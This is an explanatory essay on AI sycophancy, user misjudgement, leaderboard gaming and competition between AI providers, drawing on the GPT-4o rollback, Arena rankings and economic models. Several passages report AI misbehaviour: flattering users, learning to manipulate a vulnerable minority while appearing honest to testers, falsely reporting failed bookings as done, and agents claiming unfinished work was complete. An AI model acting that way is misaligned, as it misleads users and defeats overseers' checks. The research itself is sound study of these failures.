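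Some users tested the assistant on things they already knew. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed ideas they knew were bad and found that it supported them anyway. Users also gave the same prompt to other assistants, such as Claude or Gemini, and some reported getting criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others checked ChatGPT's answers against books or web searches, or compared different releases of it. After noticing the problem, users tried to reduce it by rewording their prompts or telling the assistant to take on a particular persona.

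Comparing assistants in this way is close to partner choice, because a user who asks two assistants the same question learns something about an outside option. But testing an assistant takes time, and testing it on a bad idea works only if the user already knows the idea is bad. People often ask for advice because they don't know whether their idea is good. Noshin and colleagues also found their posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample is largely people who had noticed it, and we can't tell from it how many users never do. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic assistant objective.

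The signs of sycophancy that are easiest to notice may matter least. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of the conversations: how flattering the assistant was, how much it agreed with the user, and how many of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Flattery was the weakest predictor of how conversations affected decisions, and the balance of arguments was the strongest. Users can easily dismiss flattery, but they can notice a missing counterargument only if they think of it themselves. These results are correlational, but they suggest that an assistant could drop the praise that annoys users and still mislead them.

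Some people still want flattery after they notice it. Noshin and colleagues found that some users looked for affirming answers, especially if they were isolated, had been through trauma or were struggling with their mental health. These users may be getting real comfort, so it would be wrong to count all of this demand as a mistake. The posts in the study don't show whether the comfort helped them in the long run.

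### Learning from results

Users might choose better if they could see how each choice turned out. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested this in a game with 975 people, some of whom chose between human and AI partners. In each round, a selector had 10 points and could ask two candidates a question and read their replies. The selector then either kept the points or invested them with one of the candidates. Invested points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back.

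In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were GPT-4o bots. The researchers told the bots the rules but not how to play. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates returned 11.4, so selectors could nearly double their points by investing in a bot but would gain little by investing in a human. The bots' replies were also about two and a half times as long as the humans' replies. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one.

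But when the researchers did not reveal which candidates were bots, selectors chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%, and expected almost the same return from both. Jiang and colleagues' analysis suggests that selectors credited human candidates with the bots' generosity and blamed the bots for the humans' selfishness. The most helpful partners were available and fairly easy to recognise, but selectors did not learn to choose them.

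Labelling the bots changed selectors' choices. In the first two rounds, they chose a bot 36% of the time and a human 53%. By the second half of the ten-round game, they chose a bot 54% of the time and a human 39%. The same reversal occurred in an 18-round game. Unlabelled bots also moved ahead in that longer game, by 50% to 41% in the second half, but selectors in that condition increasingly kept their points instead of investing.

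In the ten-round game with labels, the human candidates gave back less as they lost selectors to the bots. Selectors could learn that humans were less generous as a group, but they could not recognise an individual human who was more generous than the rest. Such a person would have kept fewer points while improving the reputation of all the human candidates, so competition gave each of them little reason to give back more. This illustrates why biologists consider reputation so important to partner choice.

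Assistants usually carry a provider's name, so in that respect users are more like the selectors who saw labels. But selectors could learn much more easily than users can. Points are easy to count, and after each round selectors saw what the rejected candidate would have given back. Someone who follows an assistant's advice to leave a job can't see how things would have gone if another assistant had advised her to stay. The bots also had no chance to adapt to what selectors liked, so the game does not show whether selectors could have resisted bots that had learned to sound generous.

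### Feeling faster and being faster

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality well even after using it. Advice about a marriage or a career is probably often a credence good. Even help with programming can be hard to judge, although developers can see whether their code works and how long it took. A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced developers badly misjudged how much AI was helping them.

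In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

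For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had needed about 119. They had reported their own times for each task, so they had the information that showed they were wrong. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Outside experts made a similar mistake. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

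The trial does not show how much AI speeds up developers now. It was small, the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the tools dated from early 2025. Developers who know their code very well may also have less to gain from help. AI might have made the work less tiring, a benefit the measured times would not include. But the developers were asked how AI affected the time they took, and their answers were off by about 40 percentage points.

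People can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them by looking at speed rather than the value of what they produce. Suppose an assistant helps someone build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart is worth only as much as two hours of her usual work. She has worked ten times as fast but produced only twice as much value as she usually does in an hour. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

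Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey can't show how large the error is in general, because it did not measure anyone's output and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

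The median respondent in the same survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. The question was hypothetical, and the answers varied widely. It also isn't clear how the answers relate to benefit, since an employee's extra output mostly goes to the employer.

A newer trial ran into trouble because some developers did not want to work without AI. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, and paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no change. Some developers had refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without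 it.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates are probably too low because the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. That seems reasonable, given how much the tools had improved. But the developers' refusal to work without AI is not independent evidence of how much time it saved them, because it depended on the same kind of judgement that had been so wrong in 2025. Their refusal also makes that judgement harder to check, since a trial needs people who are willing to do some tasks without it.

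## What happens when developers optimise models for users' approval?

Developers can make a model sycophantic without meaning to. OpenAI did so in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week, and The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

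### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several reward signals to score GPT-4o's answers during training. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers consider whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

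The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially concluded that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.6. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.8. The flattering answer moves ahead once approval counts for more than a third of the total, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same.

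OpenAI's engineers produced many candidates for the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company kept the handful with the best results on intelligence and safety tests, then A/B tested these on some users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

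The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone was less happy with HH. One member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

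OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It gave more weight to the numbers and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained straight away about unearned praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

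The previous version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, and a provider choosing between whole versions has to accept their faults along with their strengths.

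### Why users' approval missed the problem

OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests measured the same kind of ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. If users tend to overrate flattery, both the training and the tests will reward it too much. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely but would not have corrected this bias.

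Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated after a later release that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, but a test on 10,000 typical users would include only about seven of them. Their ratings would barely change the average even if they disliked the new version, and some of them might love it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but an average rating could easily miss harm of this kind.

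OpenAI's spokesperson defended counting how often users return by saying that people come back to a useful product. That is true for many tasks, since someone who keeps getting broken code will probably try another assistant. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. They found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a provider that treats every return as a success will count these people among its most satisfied customers.

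OpenAI reversed the update within days, but probably not because users were leaving. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports a fall in use before the rollback. Users shared absurd examples in public, which let others see the problem, much as an onlooking fish sees a client jolt. Sharing examples works best when the fault is easy to see. HH's praise for a soggy cereal cafe was easy to mock, but GG, whose sycophancy was less obvious, became the default again.

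### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it would help less when they keep enjoying it, as people did in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

In its second account, OpenAI also said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let more volunteers try models before release, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. These changes matter more than those in the first account because they let OpenAI use another standard to overrule users' approval. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

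In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that it responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises. So a provider that decides to reduce sycophancy can do so within months.

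The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality. Until February 2026 it kept GPT-4o available for those who missed it. At that point 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

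### How votes become a ranking

The GPT-4o case concerns one company's private tests. Public leaderboards let many companies compete for approval, and the best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. The site shows each visitor answers from two models it has chosen, and reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad".

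A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model i a strength πᵢ, so that the chance that i beats j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If three models have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the first beats the second 60% of the time, the second beats the third 67% of the time, and the first should beat the third 75% of the time, even if they have never met. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%.

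Voters may be swayed by how long and how neatly formatted an answer is. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate this effect from that of content by adding style to the calculation. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) then count as almost equal in length, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens count as very different.

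Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, and the calculation attributes about three quarters of this advantage to longer answers. The first model's adjusted chance of winning against an answer of the same length would be about 53%. With this correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues examined.

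LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis in April 2025. Length still had more than five times the effect of any other feature. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Emojis had almost no effect after controlling for length, formatting and tone.

These corrections could go too far and remove some of what benefits users along with what merely appeals to them. A longer answer may have won because it explained its reasoning, and a cheerful one because the model had good news to give. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may be correlated, and their method can't separate the two because nobody varied length at random.

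### A special version for the voters

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and drew attention to its high score on the LMArena leaderboard. However, the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second, or fifth after controlling for length and formatting. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

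LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

The drop from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. The widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models at the time. Still, the company had two versions of the same model, and voters much preferred the one tuned for them. That version fell only three places when LMArena corrected for length and formatting, so most of its advantage came from something else. That could have been better content, but part of it was probably tone, since the version fell further when LMArena also corrected for sentiment.

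### Choosing the best of 27

Meta had also tested many versions privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests and identified 27 private Meta models on the leaderboard shortly before Llama 4's release. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A provider could see how each version scored and release only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and Cohere ran some private tests of its own for the study.

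Part of the gain from publishing only the best of several scores is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a provider that can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

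The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal versions should score about 2.25 standard errors above their true level, so Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. The advantage also disappears as new votes come in after the release.

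But Arena's estimate covers only luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions that really differed, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be noise too, but new votes will confirm any lead that reflects voters' real preference. Arena considers this good because it helps providers find their best models. Whether it is good for users depends on why voters preferred that version. If versions differ more in appeal than in benefit, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of ten, new votes will remove the effect of luck but not the effect of appeal.

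Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought Arena's first response missed the main point, which was that the leaderboard encourages companies to game it if they can enter dozens of models and publish only the winner. Arena answered that any provider may test several versions, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Equal access would make the leaderboard fairer between companies, but it would also let more of them choose the versions that win the most votes.

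### How Arena has corrected its rankings

Arena has since dealt with many of the statistical problems. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena tightened its limits on repeated prompts and its filter for votes from people who had tried to make a model reveal its name. In September it started removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release, which addresses the problem of luck.

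In May 2026 Arena corrected two more biases, which it had found in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI, which runs a competing leaderboard, accounts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). However, Arena's April 2026 policy still allows providers to test several versions in private.

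A larger change is that Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. According to Arena, the leaderboard counts whether users mark a task as successful, whether they praise or complain, and whether the agent acts on their corrections. These signals are a better guide to whether the user benefited than a preference between two answers, since the user has seen some of the agent's work, but they can still mislead. For example, until September 2026 the score for acting on corrections counted only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

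Users can't object to failures they haven't noticed. In October 2026, Arena added an index of how often agents act without permission, falsely claim to have finished, or attribute decisions to users that the users never made. The index at first relied on users' objections to find these cases. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena revised it in November so that language models from several companies review each sampled session in full, and the index counts a failure only if a majority of them identify one.

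In one of Arena's examples, a user asks for slides that cover everything in some notes, and the agent's slides cover seven of the eight points. A user who doesn't check may well be satisfied, but the judges count this as a deceptive completion. Failure rates generally rose under the new method, partly because Arena also changed its definitions, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This suggests that users' objections had been a fair guide to which models failed more often, but not to how often they failed.

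### Training on simulated users

None of these cases isolates the effect of training on approval, because the developers changed several things at once. Experiments can isolate it, but researchers can't ethically train a model to manipulate vulnerable people, so they have used language models to play the users. The best-known early example is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues. They trained models on simulated users' feedback in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, or to say that a failed booking had gone through.

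When only a small minority of users responded well to manipulation, the models also learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Training favours this because it wins more approval. Suppose that 5 users in 100 approve only of a manipulative answer and the other 95 only of an honest one. A model that treats everyone alike can win approval at most 95% of the time, by being honest, but one that can tell the two groups apart can win it every time by manipulating only the five.

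A developer who tested such a model on typical users would find it honest in 95 cases out of 100. Cleaner fish also adjust their behaviour to a client's likely reaction, but a client that ranges over the reef can watch how a cleaner treats others. People usually talk to an assistant in private, so those it treats well seldom see how it treats anyone else. Williams and colleagues tried using other models to filter out bad answers during training. This helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

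Batu El and James Zou studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Their models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated customers, voters and readers, who chose the ones they liked best. Training on these choices made the models more successful in all three settings, but it generally also led them to make more misleading claims about products and spread more disinformation in campaigns and posts, even though they were instructed to stick to the truth.

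The main weakness of both experiments is that no real person took part. A language model that plays a customer may be easier to fool than a human, or fooled by different things, and a model in training can learn to exploit the quirks of that one simulation. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience also judged messages without using the product or living under the winning candidate, so nobody could discover a lie, leave or warn others. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure, *p*, was therefore zero, and appearances were the better strategy whenever they attracted more choosers than honest content did. The results describe what approval selects for when reputation is absent, and real markets should do somewhat better.

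Both experiments show that models can learn to deceive without being told to, when training rewards approval and some deceptive answers win more approval than honest ones. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users' feedback can have a similar effect, though OpenAI changed too many things at once to show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

### When approval and quality rise together

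Training on approval also often improves a model. A user who gives a thumbs-down because the code doesn't run is reporting a real failure. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, choosing the highest-scoring answer improved accuracy on most prompts but increased sycophancy on the others. Whether a developer gains or loses overall depends on the mix of questions users ask and how well they can judge the answers.

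In a controlled experiment whose results people can interpret either way, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the leaderboard. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, on 500 difficult prompts that Arena had selected from its users' requests. The copy without leaderboard data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% leaderboard data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%.

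On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Because the large gain on Arena's prompts did not carry over to MMLU, Singh and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' performance on the leaderboard without making them better in general. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a company with one month's data has seen some of the next month's questions.

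But a test of general knowledge may not measure the gain. Arena's prompts are real requests for help, including with hard problems, and a model that answers them better may be more useful without knowing more facts. The drop on MMLU was also small, and smaller with 70% leaderboard data than with 30%, so there is little sign that the training harmed the model.

The experiment can't show which reading is right because a language model, GPT-4o, judged the comparisons. Arena objected that winning these comparisons is not the same as winning real votes. Winning them also doesn't show that the retrained models helped users more. A judge biased towards long, polished answers would pick the retrained models even if their advice were no better. To find out whether the advice was better, the researchers would have had to check whether the answers were correct, or whether people who followed them solved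 their problems.

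## Does competition between AI companies favour real helpfulness?

A provider that trains its assistant to please users can still lose them to a competitor whose assistant helps them more. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simplified market, this threat can result in honest advice for users even when every provider would rather steer them.

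### When competing biases cancel

In their game, several providers each commit to an assistant, meaning a fixed rule for how to reply at any point in a conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. A user then works out how well she would do with each assistant on the questions she expects to ask, keeps the best one, and acts on what she learns from it. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does, which may differ a lot from hers.

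The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds if there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that ΣwᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and state. The user then gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned assistant would give her in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own assistant. With ε = 0.05 she loses at most 0.1, but with ε = 0.5 she could lose up to 1, which is the whole scale, so the result guarantees nothing.

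Collina and colleagues describe a doctor whose AI assistants come from drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose the right drug is worth 10 points to a patient and the wrong one 6, and half of all patients need drug A and half drug B. Company A values a prescription at its worth to the patient, plus 3 points if the doctor prescribes A or minus 3 if she prescribes B. Company B does the reverse.

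For a patient who needs drug B, company A values recommending drug B at 10 − 3 = 7 and drug A at 6 + 3 = 9. Left to itself, it would build an assistant that recommends drug A to everyone. The doctor's patients would then average 8 points, while company A would get 11 and company B would get 5.

Company B can do better by offering an honest assistant. The doctor switches to it because her patients now average 10 points, and company B also gets 10 because half of the patients receive its drug. Company A drops from 11 to 10 but can't win the doctor back with anything less honest. The companies' biases cancel out, so when honest advice gives patients 2 more points, it gives the companies 4 more between them. At least one company must then gain by offering honest advice, which is the main idea of the proof.

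Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider helped her significantly.

### Biases that providers share

Biases cancel only if the providers want different things. Suppose instead that both companies gain 5 points from any prescription, and that a few patients would do best without a drug. For these patients, going without a drug is worth 10 points and taking either drug is worth 6. Counting its own gain, each company values a prescription at 11 and no prescription at 10, so neither gains by offering an assistant that advises against the drug. The doctor therefore can't find an honest assistant by comparing the two.

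Flattery is probably a bias of this kind, because every provider may gain when users feel validated and come back. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann compared leaned towards the user's side on average, so a user who leaves one flattering assistant will probably find another. When they tested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of supporting arguments differed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

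Biases might also cancel by chance. If each provider aims at the user's goal but misses it in its own random direction, the average of many providers will be close to that goal. Collina and colleagues show that more than ln(2AY/δ)/(2ε²) independent providers are enough, where A is the number of possible actions, Y is the number of possible states and δ is the permitted failure probability. For ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 415 providers.

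Fewer providers may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case and gives every provider equal weight. But a few companies serve most users, and they train on similar data with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Researchers tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can come closer to a person's values than any single model. They reworded a prompt in 100 ways and had a model rate films under each version. The best weighted mixture predicted people's average ratings with about 75% less error than the best single version. A simple average did worse than that single version. On ethical scenarios, the best mixture had about 52% less error.

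These results support the mathematical idea more than they support its application to the AI market. Rewording a prompt produces much milder disagreements than a sponsor's money might, and the ethics test used the same model with the original prompt in place of a person.

### When the user misjudges

The theorem also assumes that the user judges every assistant correctly, uses each one as well as possible and draws the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this is unrealistic, and the experiments on users' choices give good reason to doubt it.

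Suppose the doctor overrates an agreeable assistant by 3 points. If Company A makes its biased assistant agreeable, that assistant seems worth 11 and beats an honest one worth 10. Company B can respond with an assistant that is both honest and agreeable, which seems worth 13. So a pleasant manner does little harm if any provider can combine it with good advice. But if the doctor's first guess was wrong and she wants to hear that it was right, no assistant can both be honest and give her what she wants.

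In the model, providers care about what users do and want customers only as a way to influence them. A company whose assistant nobody picks still earns points whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. Some real providers fit this fairly well. Amazon, for example, earns money when people buy things. According to Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, shoppers who use Amazon's assistant, Rufus, are nearly twice as likely to buy as those who don't. That doesn't show that Rufus persuades them, since people who ask about a product may already be close to buying it.

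Company B had its own reason to want honest advice, because company A's assistant was keeping drug B from patients who needed it. A provider that depends on subscriptions and cares only about how many customers it has lacks such a reason. It will offer whatever users judge to be best, which is good for users who judge well and bad for those who mistake what appeals to them for what benefits them.

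### One assistant for everyone or one for each user

A real assistant serves many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to this case. If providers can tailor their assistants to each user, and a version of the weighted-average condition holds for each user, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows what all the relevant providers know. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, all users can end up with almost no benefit even when that condition holds.

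A simplified version of their example has two users, Maya and Tom, who each need a fact that both providers know. Provider 1 gets 1 point if Maya acts on the fact and 3 points if Tom doesn't. Provider 2 gets 1 point if Tom acts on it and 3 if Maya doesn't. With one assistant for everyone, both providers withhold the fact and get 3 points each. If provider 1 revealed it, both Maya and Tom would learn it, and provider 1 would get only 1 point.

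With tailored assistants, provider 1 can tell only Maya the fact and hope for 4 points. Provider 2 reasons the same way about Tom, so both users learn the fact and each provider gets 1 point. The providers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the shadowbirds that all grew long tails, and here the users benefit.

Collina and colleagues have in mind assistants that remember past conversations or build profiles of their users, but their model assumes that each user sees what every provider would offer her before she chooses. In reality, her current provider knows her well, and its competitors may know nothing about her. An assistant that knows its user can also learn what she is easily fooled by, as happened in the experiments with simulated users. Personalisation should therefore help people who can judge the results, but it may hurt those who can't.

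### Advice that users cannot check

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973, and car repair is a standard example. A mechanic may replace a part that still works, do too little to fix the fault, or charge for work he never did. The car's owner often can't tell, because the mechanic both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair. Similarly, an assistant that reviews a contract is also the user's main source of information about how much review the contract needed.

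Getting a second opinion is the usual remedy, but it takes time and effort. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models consumers searching among experts, some honest and some opportunistic. Overtreatment and undertreatment can coexist, and consumers can end up worse off when the share of honest experts rises, because they accept recommendations more readily and the remaining opportunists have more to gain from cheating. The false cleanerfish similarly benefits from the trust that real cleaners have earned. A market of mostly good assistants could therefore make users less careful with the bad ones.

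Legal liability removes only some of these problems. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulated markets in which language models played both the experts and the consumers. Every consumer approached an expert when experts had to solve the consumer's problem, while some stayed away under the other rules. But experts still charged for the expensive treatment when the problem was small, unless their instructions told them to dislike unequal outcomes. Prices also stayed close to the monopoly price, at about 8, although theory predicts 5 under competition. Real buyers might have resisted more than the language models did.

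### Slanting answers towards what users believe

Credence goods give sellers an opportunity to cheat. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that a seller may also distort information to look honest and accurate. They studied news outlets whose readers don't know how good the reporting is. Readers reasonably trust an outlet more when its reports fit what they already believe, so an outlet that wants a good reputation has a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs.

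Suppose a reader thinks a policy has a 60% chance of working. A good outlet always knows the truth, while a poor one has evidence that is right 75% of the time. The reader thinks the outlet she is reading is equally likely to be good or poor, and she expects it to report honestly. For her, there is a 60% chance that a good outlet will say the policy works and a 55% chance that a poor one will. If the outlet says the policy works, her confidence that it is good rises from 50% to 52%. If it says the policy fails, her confidence falls to 47%.

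Now suppose a poor outlet has evidence that the policy fails. The evidence has a 67% chance of being right, but the outlet will look better if it says the policy works. However, the reader may later learn the truth. If she does, she will know that an outlet that got it wrong is poor, and her confidence in one that got it right will rise to 57%. With these numbers, honesty gives the outlet a better average reputation if the truth comes out in more than about 21% of cases.

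Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition can reduce slant, because a second outlet may reveal what the first got wrong. Asking two assistants the same question can also reveal errors. But if both slant their answers towards what the user believes, she may take their agreement as confirmation.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is on some tasks, but the user wants help with a different task. The company wants the assistant to look just as reliable on that task. When answers are estimates rather than a choice between two options, the result reverses, and the assistant exaggerates.

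Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $100,000, and the assistant's best estimate is $120,000. A well-informed assistant relies less on the user's guess, so its honest answers are often far from that guess. An assistant with weak evidence should stay closer to the guess, which lets users see that its evidence is weak. To look better informed, it has to give answers further from the guess. With the reliability levels in one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the best answer for the company would be about $136,000 if users never checked. It would be $124,000 if they checked a quarter of all answers at random, and $121,000 if they checked every one.

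People tend to accept answers they expected and look more closely at surprising ones, rather than checking at random. An assistant that is less reliable than advertised can therefore avoid scrutiny by staying close to what the user already believes. In a version of the example where users rarely check expected answers and check about a quarter of surprising ones, the assistant shifts about 85% of its answers towards the user's belief, even though nobody rewards agreement. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove this incentive, and that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

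Cheng and Reshidi's model unrealistically assumes that the company knows exactly how unreliable its assistant is in each field and chooses the distortion in advance, and that users know its policy. But training on users' reactions might produce a similar pattern without anyone planning it, if users mainly notice, and so punish, the errors that surprise them. The model also predicts that sycophancy fades where an assistant is as reliable as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that language models give in more often to a self-declared expert's mistakes in international law than in elementary mathematics. This fits the prediction, though they may also just be better at recognising mistakes in arithmetic.

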